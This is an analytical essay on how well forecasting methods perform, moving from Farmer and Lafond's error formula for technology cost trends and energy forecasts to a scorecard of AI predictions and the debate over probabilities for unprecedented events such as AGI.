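Knowing that errors grow is less useful than knowing how large they are likely to be for a particular forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this and tested it:

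1. They took the natural logarithm of a technology's cost in each year, which turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line.
2. They assumed that each yearly change is the sum of a constant drift and a random shock. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage of materials raises the cost by 10% this year, next year's change starts from the higher level. This is a random walk with drift.
3. They estimated the drift by averaging the last $m$ yearly changes, and extended it from the latest cost.
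4. They calculated how large the error should be at each lead time.
5. They divided every actual error by its expected size. If the model is right, the results should follow the same distribution for beer three years ahead as for transistors fifteen years ahead.

The last step lets researchers pool the evidence. Most of the series are too short to test the model by themselves, but 53 technologies together provided 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years. (Many of these overlap, so Farmer and Lafond used simulated data to work out how much the results could vary by chance.)

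In the simplest version, if $s$ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost after $t$ years is

$$s^2\left(t+\frac{t^2}{m}\right).$$

The $t$ comes from future shocks. Some will raise the cost and others will lower it, so they partly cancel, and the typical error from this source grows only with the square root of the lead time.

The $t^2/m$ term comes from error in estimating the drift. The average of $m$ noisy changes has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{m}$. The same error is added every year, so after $t$ years it has grown to $ts/\sqrt{m}$, which gives $s^2t^2/m$ when squared. The two sources of error are equal when the lead time equals the number of past changes, and error in the drift matters more at longer lead times.

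The table gives the one-standard-deviation error, as a factor, for an example technology with yearly shocks of 0.15, or roughly 15%, and 15 past changes. A factor of 1.5 means the actual cost has about a two-thirds chance of falling between the forecast divided by 1.5 and the forecast multiplied by 1.5.

| Lead time | From future shocks ($t$) | From misjudged drift ($t^2/m$) | Error, simple formula | Error, correlated shocks |
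|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 years | 10 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 20 years | 20 | 26.7 | 2.8 | 4.0 |

The last column includes a correction, because the squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice what the simple formula predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that persist, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They represent the carry-over by a number $\theta$, and the expected squared error becomes

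$$\frac{s^2}{1+\theta^2}\left[-2\theta+\left(1+\frac{2(m-1)\theta}{m}+\theta^2\right)\left(t+\frac{t^2}{m}\right)\right].$$

When $\theta=0$, this reduces to the simple formula. The table uses their preferred value, $\theta=0.63$. A forecaster also has to estimate $s$ from the same few years of data, which multiplies the expected squared error by $(m-1)/(m-3)$. In the example, this raises the error at 20 years from a factor of 4.0 to about 4.5.

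### How well the formula did

The value of 0.63 is somewhat suspect, because Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors they were trying to explain. When they estimated the carry-over directly from the cost series, they got about 0.25, and with that value the model predicted errors that were too small. So the hindcasts didn't independently confirm the width of the margins.

Farmer and Lafond's results support the predicted growth of error margins with lead time. A single value of $\theta$ gave a good match at lead times from 1 to 20 years, which wasn't guaranteed, and the rescaled errors followed the predicted distribution closely. Errors also shrank as Farmer and Lafond used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes. If drifts often changed permanently, older data would have been misleading, and using more of it should have made the forecasts worse.

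At lead times beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall more slowly than the trend implied, which favours the sceptics. Few series were long enough to test this, but the result suggests that the central estimate in a long forecast may be too optimistic as well as uncertain.

Farmer and Lafond can at least answer a sceptic who asks how anyone knows that a trend will continue. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the logarithm of their price had been falling by about 0.10 a year. From 33 past changes, they calculated roughly a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. The same parameters give a central forecast of about $0.30 for 2023, with a one-standard-deviation error of a factor of two. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) estimates the actual cost that year at about $0.26. The comparison is only approximate because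 the two figures use different data and dollars of different years, but this was a real forecast, and the actual cost was well within its margin of error.

### Trends against experts on energy costs

Researchers have compared trend forecasts with the alternatives most often in energy. In 2021 Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws. A 2026 paper on geothermal power, *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, cites them as finding that the cost curves outperformed the experts. But according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), all the methods tended to underestimate cost reductions. The trend forecasts were therefore biased in the opposite direction from the long-range hindcasts.

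Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, report that most large models of the energy system have also overestimated the cost of renewable technologies and underestimated how fast they would spread. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 models. In 85% of the scenarios, solar costs in 2040 were above their central forecast. Most of the gap disappeared when they corrected the models' outdated starting costs, which suggests that the modellers had assumed reasonable rates of progress.

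Experts can also be too optimistic. For several decades, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three, while actual costs tended to rise. Extrapolating past costs would have been more accurate in both cases, because it would have predicted that solar power would get cheaper and nuclear power would not.

The method's developers have done much of this testing themselves. Farmer co-wrote the studies led by Nagy, Lafond, Way and Baumgärtner, as well as his own with Lafond. That doesn't make the results wrong, and hindcasts are easy to repeat, but the comparison would be stronger if more of the evidence came from critics.

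### When one part of the cost stops falling

A single trend line can hide differences between the parts of a technology's cost. In their newest forecast, Baumgärtner and Farmer divided the cost of building wind and solar farms into the main equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year. For wind, turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs haven't fallen. A likely reason is that manufacturers made wind power cheaper by building larger turbines, which are harder to install.

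If half of a total cost of 100 falls by 4% a year and the other half stays the same, the total at first falls by 2% a year. Someone who extended that rate would expect the total to reach 60 after 25 years and 36 after 50. It would instead reach 68 and 56, because the fixed half makes up a growing share. For this reason, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour and to be $43 in 2050. They expect solar power to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour by then.

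The solar forecast uses Moore's law. At their current growth rates, wind and solar would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow. Under Wright's law, slower growth means slower learning, which raises the 2050 forecast for solar to $12–15, so the choice between the two laws begins to matter at long lead times. Baumgärtner and Farmer didn't test their global forecasts by hindcasting, since two short series would have been uninformative. They relied instead on the method's record with other technologies.

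New technologies have even less history. In *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 paper on machines that make hydrogen from water, equally defensible models gave very different cost forecasts even with the same rate of learning. To get round the shortage of data, Sievert and colleagues asked experts about things they know better than future prices: how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising. They then looked up how fast similar technologies had become cheaper. When they tried this on solar and wind power, 83–100% of their projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs, according to the geothermal paper.

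### The technologies that aren't in the sample

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil and maize. This was reasonable because they were studying technologies that improve. But they judged improvement over each whole series, including the years being hindcast, so they excluded nuclear power using data that a forecaster in 1970 couldn't have had.

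Other technologies never entered the dataset, because most of the data came from already published cost curves, and people seldom publish one for a product that failed after three years. Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias" for this reason. The sample is also less varied than the number of technologies suggests, since 39 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 are chemicals or metals and only four are computer hardware or electronic components.

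A random walk with constant drift also assumes that the average rate of change never shifts permanently. Farmer and Lafond reply that some of their series contain such shifts, so the errors they measured already include them, and that the shifts were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. This is a good defence for an established product that resembles those in the sample, but a weaker one for a technology that might reach a limit, or change how fast it improves, in a way that products such as polystyrene never did.

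Even a perfect cost forecast would leave out much of what people want to know about a technology's future. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, but solar power supplied less than 1% of the world's electricity that year. A forecaster would still have had to answer Schnaars's questions about buyers and alternatives separately.

### Seven years of AI measurements

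Within AI forecasting, the method applies most directly to the price of computing. Farmer and Lafond's sample includes transistors, with 38 years of costs, a drift of −0.50 a year and yearly shocks of 0.24. These figures imply that the price will fall by a factor of about 150 over ten years, with a one-standard-deviation error of a factor of about three, or a little over two years of progress. A forecaster using a compute-based model could apply the same method to up-to-date chip prices. The method cannot be used to forecast the amount of computation that a transformative system would need, because there is no past series to extend.

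METR's series of time horizons begins in 2019, so it provides only about seven yearly changes. It also measures performance rather than cost. If we assume that it nevertheless behaves like the technologies in the sample, the formula gives a rough idea of the uncertainty.

Faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond fitted both a straight line and a power law to this relationship. METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days corresponds to a logarithmic growth rate of 1.29 a year, well above the 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the sample. At that growth rate, the straight line gives yearly shocks of about 1.0 and the power law about 0.6. With seven past changes and both corrections, the one-standard-deviation error five years ahead is a factor of 17 to 100.

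A fast trend covers a factor of 17 in about two years and a factor of 100 in about three and a half, so it is more informative about dates than those factors suggest. If the trend puts a milestone five years away, the milestone could easily come two years early or three and a half years late, but a forecaster who trusted the model would be surprised if it took twenty years.

A forecaster could instead estimate the size of the shocks from METR's own series, but it has only seven changes, so the true size could be anywhere from about two-thirds to more than twice the estimate. The formula also treats past data as exact, whereas each time horizon is uncertain by a factor of about two. Breaking the series into quarters would add data points and so improve the estimate of the shocks, but not of the drift, which depends only on the first and last measurements.

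The hardest choice is which drift to use. Measured from 2024, METR's doubling time was only 109 days. Extrapolated five years ahead, that rate and the long-run rate give time horizons that differ by a factor of about 170. The formula can't give a margin of error for the recent trend alone, because it requires at least four yearly changes and fewer than three years have passed since the start of 2024.

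Fitting the model to the whole series treats the faster progress since 2024 as a run of lucky shocks around a constant drift. That may be right, but if reasoning models or AI's help with its own development have permanently raised the pace, the central forecast is too slow. If the recent pace depended on spending that can't keep growing, a forecast that extends the faster rate would be too fast. Farmer and Lafond could check how much such breaks matter for ordinary technologies with thousands of hindcasts, but METR's series is a single case with one apparent break.

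## How forecasts about AI have fared

METR's measurements cover only seven years, but people have been predicting dates for advances in AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. The best-known early forecasts were far too optimistic. Many forecasts made since 2020 have been too cautious about what AI models can do, though forecasts of how AI affects firms and the public have had more mixed results.

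### Simon and Minsky

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, published *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess and theorem predictions came true almost thirty years late. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov.

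Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Critics more often quote a 1970 article in Life magazine, in which Minsky supposedly said this would take three to eight years. He disputed that quotation, so his book is better evidence of what he predicted.

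In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong and two colleagues examined five well-known cases and found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. One case was the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers thought ten scientists could make a significant advance in a single summer.

But the founders of a field may be its most optimistic members. When Donald Michie polled computer scientists in the early 1970s, most apparently thought human-level AI was more than forty years away. Their forecasts were more accurate than Simon's, but few people quote them.

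Simon expected a computer chess champion too early, but doubters also made mistakes about chess computers. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion but could only play chess.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to get beyond anecdotes by using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

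"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To", a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, tested two popular jokes about such forecasts. The first is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support this. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, had some truth in it. Of the 62 predictions attributed to experts, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 attributed to non-experts.

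The most quoted conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this conclusion rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala had read one column as recording whether each person was an expert, but it recorded how the person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. An expert who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and three others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

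Armstrong then divided the predictions by who had made them.

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to name a date 10 to 25 years ahead, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The difference could mean that AGI researchers knew more, but people who think AGI is close are also more likely to work on it.

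The clustering survives the correction, at least among AGI researchers and futurists. It suggests that many forecasters picked a date that felt comfortably far off instead of calculating one. But it doesn't show that their dates were wrong. A forecast of "twenty years" made in 1965 failed, but the same forecast made in 2010 refers to 2030, so the clustering alone can't tell us whether it is wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions resembled the rest, but only predictions with early dates could have failed by 2012.

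### Experts who expected too little

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters for probabilities on 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
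|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These results would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1 if the four questions were independent. The evidence is much weaker than that because progress in the same kind of language model lay behind all four. Still, both groups erred in the same direction on every question, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, erred more.

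The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters beat neither a rule that extended the current trend nor one that assumed no change. Both rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

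The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in a later survey, which closed in December 2025. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately.

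This apparent leap of five years' progress in a few weeks rests on a small number of problems. A commenter pointed out that the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leaders had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. With so few problems, a 95% interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from roughly 15% to 58%. The problem set also changes, so later models may score lower on a different one. The experts' forecast was too low by the question's own rules, but this result is weak evidence of how far off they were.

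METR's March 2025 trend was also too slow, although critics at the time thought it too aggressive. Extending it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest model in the study, gives a time horizon of just over three hours for February 2026. That month, METR measured seven to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the tasks included. A doubling time of four months would have given seven and a half hours, so the faster progress visible since 2024 was a better guide than the longer trend.

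Cotra's biological anchors model underestimated algorithmic progress, according to a retrospective quoted in a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The retrospective found that she was close on spending and the price of computation. But she had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, needing less computation for the same result, and the retrospective puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Her figure came mainly from one study of an old image-recognition task, on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. She had said she was least certain about this part of the model.

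Superforecasters may also have underestimated how soon AI would match them. In February 2026 their median forecast was that AI would beat their score on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting ability, by 2028, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services. By July the Forecasting Research Institute was claiming parity in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Dominus (2026) disputes part of this claim in *The copier line*. On questions taken from prediction markets, entrants see the market price, and none of the 527 people and systems tested had reliably improved on it.

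### One year ahead

Forecasters do better when the date is close and the quantity is already tracked. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the actual outcomes.

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
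| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, soon revised to 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon revised to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
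| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters expected fast progress. Half of them thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet they underestimated revenue by almost half. An outdated starting figure explains only part of this, because tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion.

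People who expected transformative AI by 2030 made one-year forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected it later. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, short-run accuracy was likewise uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risks. Good one-year forecasts are therefore weak evidence for anyone's view of 2040. Two people can agree about how AI will score on tests next year and disagree about whether those scores mean transformative AI is any closer.

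Forecasts for just one year ahead can fail too. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year, has marked 69 of its own predictions since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Bold claims by individuals often did worse. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. It also records that the programmer Victor Taelin bet up to $100,000 that one particular system would be an AGI by the end of that year, which it wasn't.

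### AI 2027 against events

Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* contains enough dates and numbers to check against events. Lifland told AXRP that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved a year later.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates a "pace of progress" for each measure, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall estimate for 2025 is about 0.65.

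That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, where the scenario did well. Averaging all the predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred to average by category, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got 58–66%. This seems reasonable, and it gives the scenario a lower score.

Individual results varied widely:

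- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.
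- The speed-up that AI gave to software research was far behind. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score of 17% on this measure was mostly due to a change of mind about the starting point. METR had since found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. Part of that rise may come from a change in the grading, because the project had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores that the scenario had predicted poorly.

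They also acknowledged errors about politics. In the scenario, China starts to take AGI seriously in mid-2026, merges its AI projects and concentrates its computing power. The authors saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the authors estimated that the actual lead was at most two months. Many of the scenario's descriptions fit events, such as coding agents that were useful but unreliable, though some were easy to get right. The authors admit that one passage, about how companies train their models, was already true when they published it.

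Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), also did better on technology than on its social effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it almost entirely right and lists some exceptions. American restrictions on chip exports and AI's mastery of the board game Diplomacy both came in 2022, though the scenario had predicted them for 2024 and 2025. But the predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen.

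The predictions in *AI 2027* for 2025 mostly continued trends that many people expected to continue. A good score on them is therefore hardly evidence for the scenario's distinctive claim, that progress accelerates sharply once AI does the research. Stretching the rest of the scenario to match the measured pace of 65% would put the rise from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027, but this calculation assumes that the acceleration happens.

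### titotal's critique of the timeline model

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main target was a curve that gave the time horizon faster than exponential growth. On this curve, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, infinitely many doublings take

$$T\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=10T.$$

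If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite within 40 months, whether it starts at an hour or at a second. The result therefore depends much more on the assumed 10% than on anything METR has measured. titotal also objected that the curve fitted the earlier measurements badly, and that the authors had publicised a graph that didn't match their own model.

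Lifland accepted and corrected several of the errors, but he defended the idea of faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that an AI that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. This is a reason to expect the curve to steepen at some point, but not to expect each doubling to take 10% less time than the last, starting now.

The authors later conceded many of the disputed points. In August 2026 they wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including strong disagreement about how far growth exceeds an exponential, which can change the forecast date enormously. They gave more weight to coding uplift instead. Lifland also noted that his own median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 when the old model's was December 2028, because he had allowed for unknown mistakes in the model. By then he thought 2030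 looked more accurate.

By November the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 after all, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. If that is right, the early date will have been close for reasons the old model didn't include, and titotal's criticism of the model will still hold.

### Brooks's scorecard and the Metaculus dates

Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to mark them every year until 2050. His latest scorecard is from January 2026. Many of the predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. He gave 2030 as the earliest date for an AI system with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse, and 2048 for a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog.

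A prediction that something won't happen before a given date can fail only if the event comes early, so a cautious forecaster can be right many times just by waiting. How impressive those correct predictions are depends on what other people expected. Brooks deserves credit on self-driving cars, because in 2018 several car makers were promising them within about three years, and people still drive nearly all cars today. Correctly doubting that a robot dog was imminent would deserve less credit, because fewer people expected one.

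He also predicted that a widely recognised "next big thing" beyond deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling this. That scoring is generous, since language models are a form of deep learning. In the 2026 scorecard he added predictions for the next decade, including one that robots' hands will still be far clumsier than people's in 2036.

On Metaculus, the crowd's forecast date for AGI fell from 2041 to 2031 in the year to February 2024. By July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 for what appears to be the same question. The expected wait had shortened only from seven years to a little over six, although nearly two and a half years had passed and AI models had beaten many forecasts. Nobody can score these forecasts until AGI arrives, but a ten-year shift within one year shows that the crowd's earlier estimate left out something important,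 and its current one may too.

Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, experts and superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040.

### From test scores to finished products

A forecaster can be right about what AI models can do but wrong about how many firms will use them, or right about both but wrong about what happens to the economy, so each of these forecasts needs to be scored separately.

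How quickly firms appear to be adopting AI depends on the measure. The three AI companies in Epoch's comparison increased their combined revenue rate almost fivefold in 2025. Yet the share of American firms that report using AI on the Census Bureau's survey rose only from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to an August 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. These figures can both be correct if most of the new revenue comes from customers who already used AI and now use far more of it. A forecast of "adoption" therefore needs to specify whether it means revenue or the share of firms using AI.

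The effect on programmers is just as hard to measure. In a later METR study, AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought the result was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at 1.25 times in one survey and 4 times in another seven months later. The AI Futures Project, whose newest forecasts depend on this measure more than any other, has said it wishes it had better estimates.

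Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with finished products in a 2026 study that MIT Sloan summarised. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but it raised software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Simple arithmetic shows how a large gain at one stage can become a small one at the end. If coding takes up a share $f$ of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding $u$ times as fast, then the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

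$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/u}.$$

An increase of 180% means $u=2.8$. If coding is 36% of the work, the whole job becomes 1.3 times as fast, which matches the 30% rise in releases. Even infinitely fast coding would make the job only 1.56 times as fast, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and get it approved. The study didn't measure $f$ in this way, and programmers may also have used AI to write code that nobody needed. But the example shows why rapid progress in coding doesn't by itself refute a forecast of slow economic change.

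It doesn't prove them right either. AI may take over the other 64% of the work, which would remove the limit. Firms may also need years to reorganise around a new tool, which would delay the gains. Almost no serious forecast of economic transformation has reached its target date. Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, for example, runs until 2034.

### Which sceptical claims events have tested

AI forecasts have not always run ahead of reality. Those by Simon, Minsky and Musk did, but the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, the 2025 revenue forecasts and METR's original trend did not. A sceptic can therefore no longer assume that every AI forecast errs in the same direction, and people who confidently ruled out particular achievements within a few years have often been wrong over the past decade.

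Sceptics have been right to distrust confident dates for human-level AI, and right that people who understand a technology may misjudge how others will respond to it. AI Digest readers expected three times as much public concern as there was, and *AI 2027* made the same mistake and was also wrong about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) expected AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and four as open or too early to grade. The one clear failure is the prediction that freely available models would fall away, which depended on what companies chose to release as well as on technology.

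The claim that matters most to local sceptics, that nobody can give useful probabilities for transformative AI decades ahead, is still untested. Some shorter-term forecasts can be checked soon. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%.

A question from the 2022 tournament asks whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Another deadline passing without the event would therefore be very weak evidence about which group had the better view of AI.

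## Whether unprecedented events can be given useful probabilities

Some critics think probabilities for unprecedented events, such as the arrival of AGI, mean very little. An insurer who gives a driver a 5% chance of an accident can check the figure against thousands of similar drivers, but nobody can observe thousands of similar worlds and count how often AGI arrives.

### One event in three reference classes

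The insurer's similar drivers are a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new case to estimate its probability. Every event belongs to many reference classes, which can give very different probabilities. The table shows three for the arrival of transformative AI by the end of 2050.

| Reference class | Past record | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic changes as large as the industrial revolution | Two (farming and industry) in about 12,000 years | 0.4% |
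| Years of AI research | No success in 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop | 25% |
| Innovations that professional forecasters call very likely | About 45 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 arrived on time | 45% |

The middle figure comes from Laplace's rule of succession, with each year treated as one draw from the urn. After 70 failures, the chance of another failure is 71/72, then 72/73, and so on. Over 24 years these fractions multiply to 71/95, which leaves about a 25% chance of success.

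The arithmetic is correct in all three rows, yet the highest answer is more than a hundred times the lowest. Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. But economic revolutions and confidently predicted innovations are overlapping classes, neither is narrower than the other, and the narrowest class of all contains only the event itself. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that any account of probability, not just one that defines it as a frequency, either faces this problem or avoids it by giving no guidance about what to believe.

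Someone who makes many predictions can reduce the reference class problem. An insurer, for example, can check whether her probabilities match the observed frequencies among young drivers, city drivers and owners of old cars, and correct them where they don't. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) defends this approach for large sets of predictions, but the approach doesn't settle the probability of a single case.

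### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, which people can measure using statistics or the symmetry of a die, and uncertainty, which they have no such basis for measuring. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in 1937. He thought people could calculate the odds at roulette, but he wrote "We simply do not know" about the odds of a European war or the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete.

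Knight thought that business owners constantly act on estimates they can't justify with statistics, and that profit is their reward for bearing the uncertainty. He didn't conclude that people should refuse to estimate. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the odds at which she would bet. Suppose a government cares only about the money and refuses to pay $1 million for a measure that would certainly prevent a possible $1 billion loss. It is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 0.1%, even if no official names a figure. Ramsey's approach shows how decisions can imply probabilities, but it doesn't show that those probabilities are any good.

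Forecasters try to move from uncertainty towards risk by dividing a question into parts. Jhrosenberg posted a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum for himself and a colleague, who accepted that nuclear war is close to a definitional example of Knight's uncertainty but thought it was easier to forecast in pieces. For instance, one could ask separately how likely a conventional war is and how likely it would be to escalate.

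When a forecast is broken into stages, the probabilities given to each stage can also be wrong. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal cites Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and $0.5^6$ is about 0.016. But a candidate who survives the first stage has shown some strength, so his chances at later stages should rise. With 50% at the first stage and 80% at each of the other five, the estimate would have been about 16%.

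### Narayanan and Kapoor's three objections

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply these doubts to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of a probability that nobody can justify to the public, though they don't object in principle to giving unique events probabilities or to forecasting as research. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, by deduction or by offering a subjective estimate, and they think all three fail in this case.

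Inductive estimates need a reference class. Using a different dataset might change an insurer's estimate of accident risk by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. A Greek exit from the euro was harder to classify, because one could compare it to failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For extinction through AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

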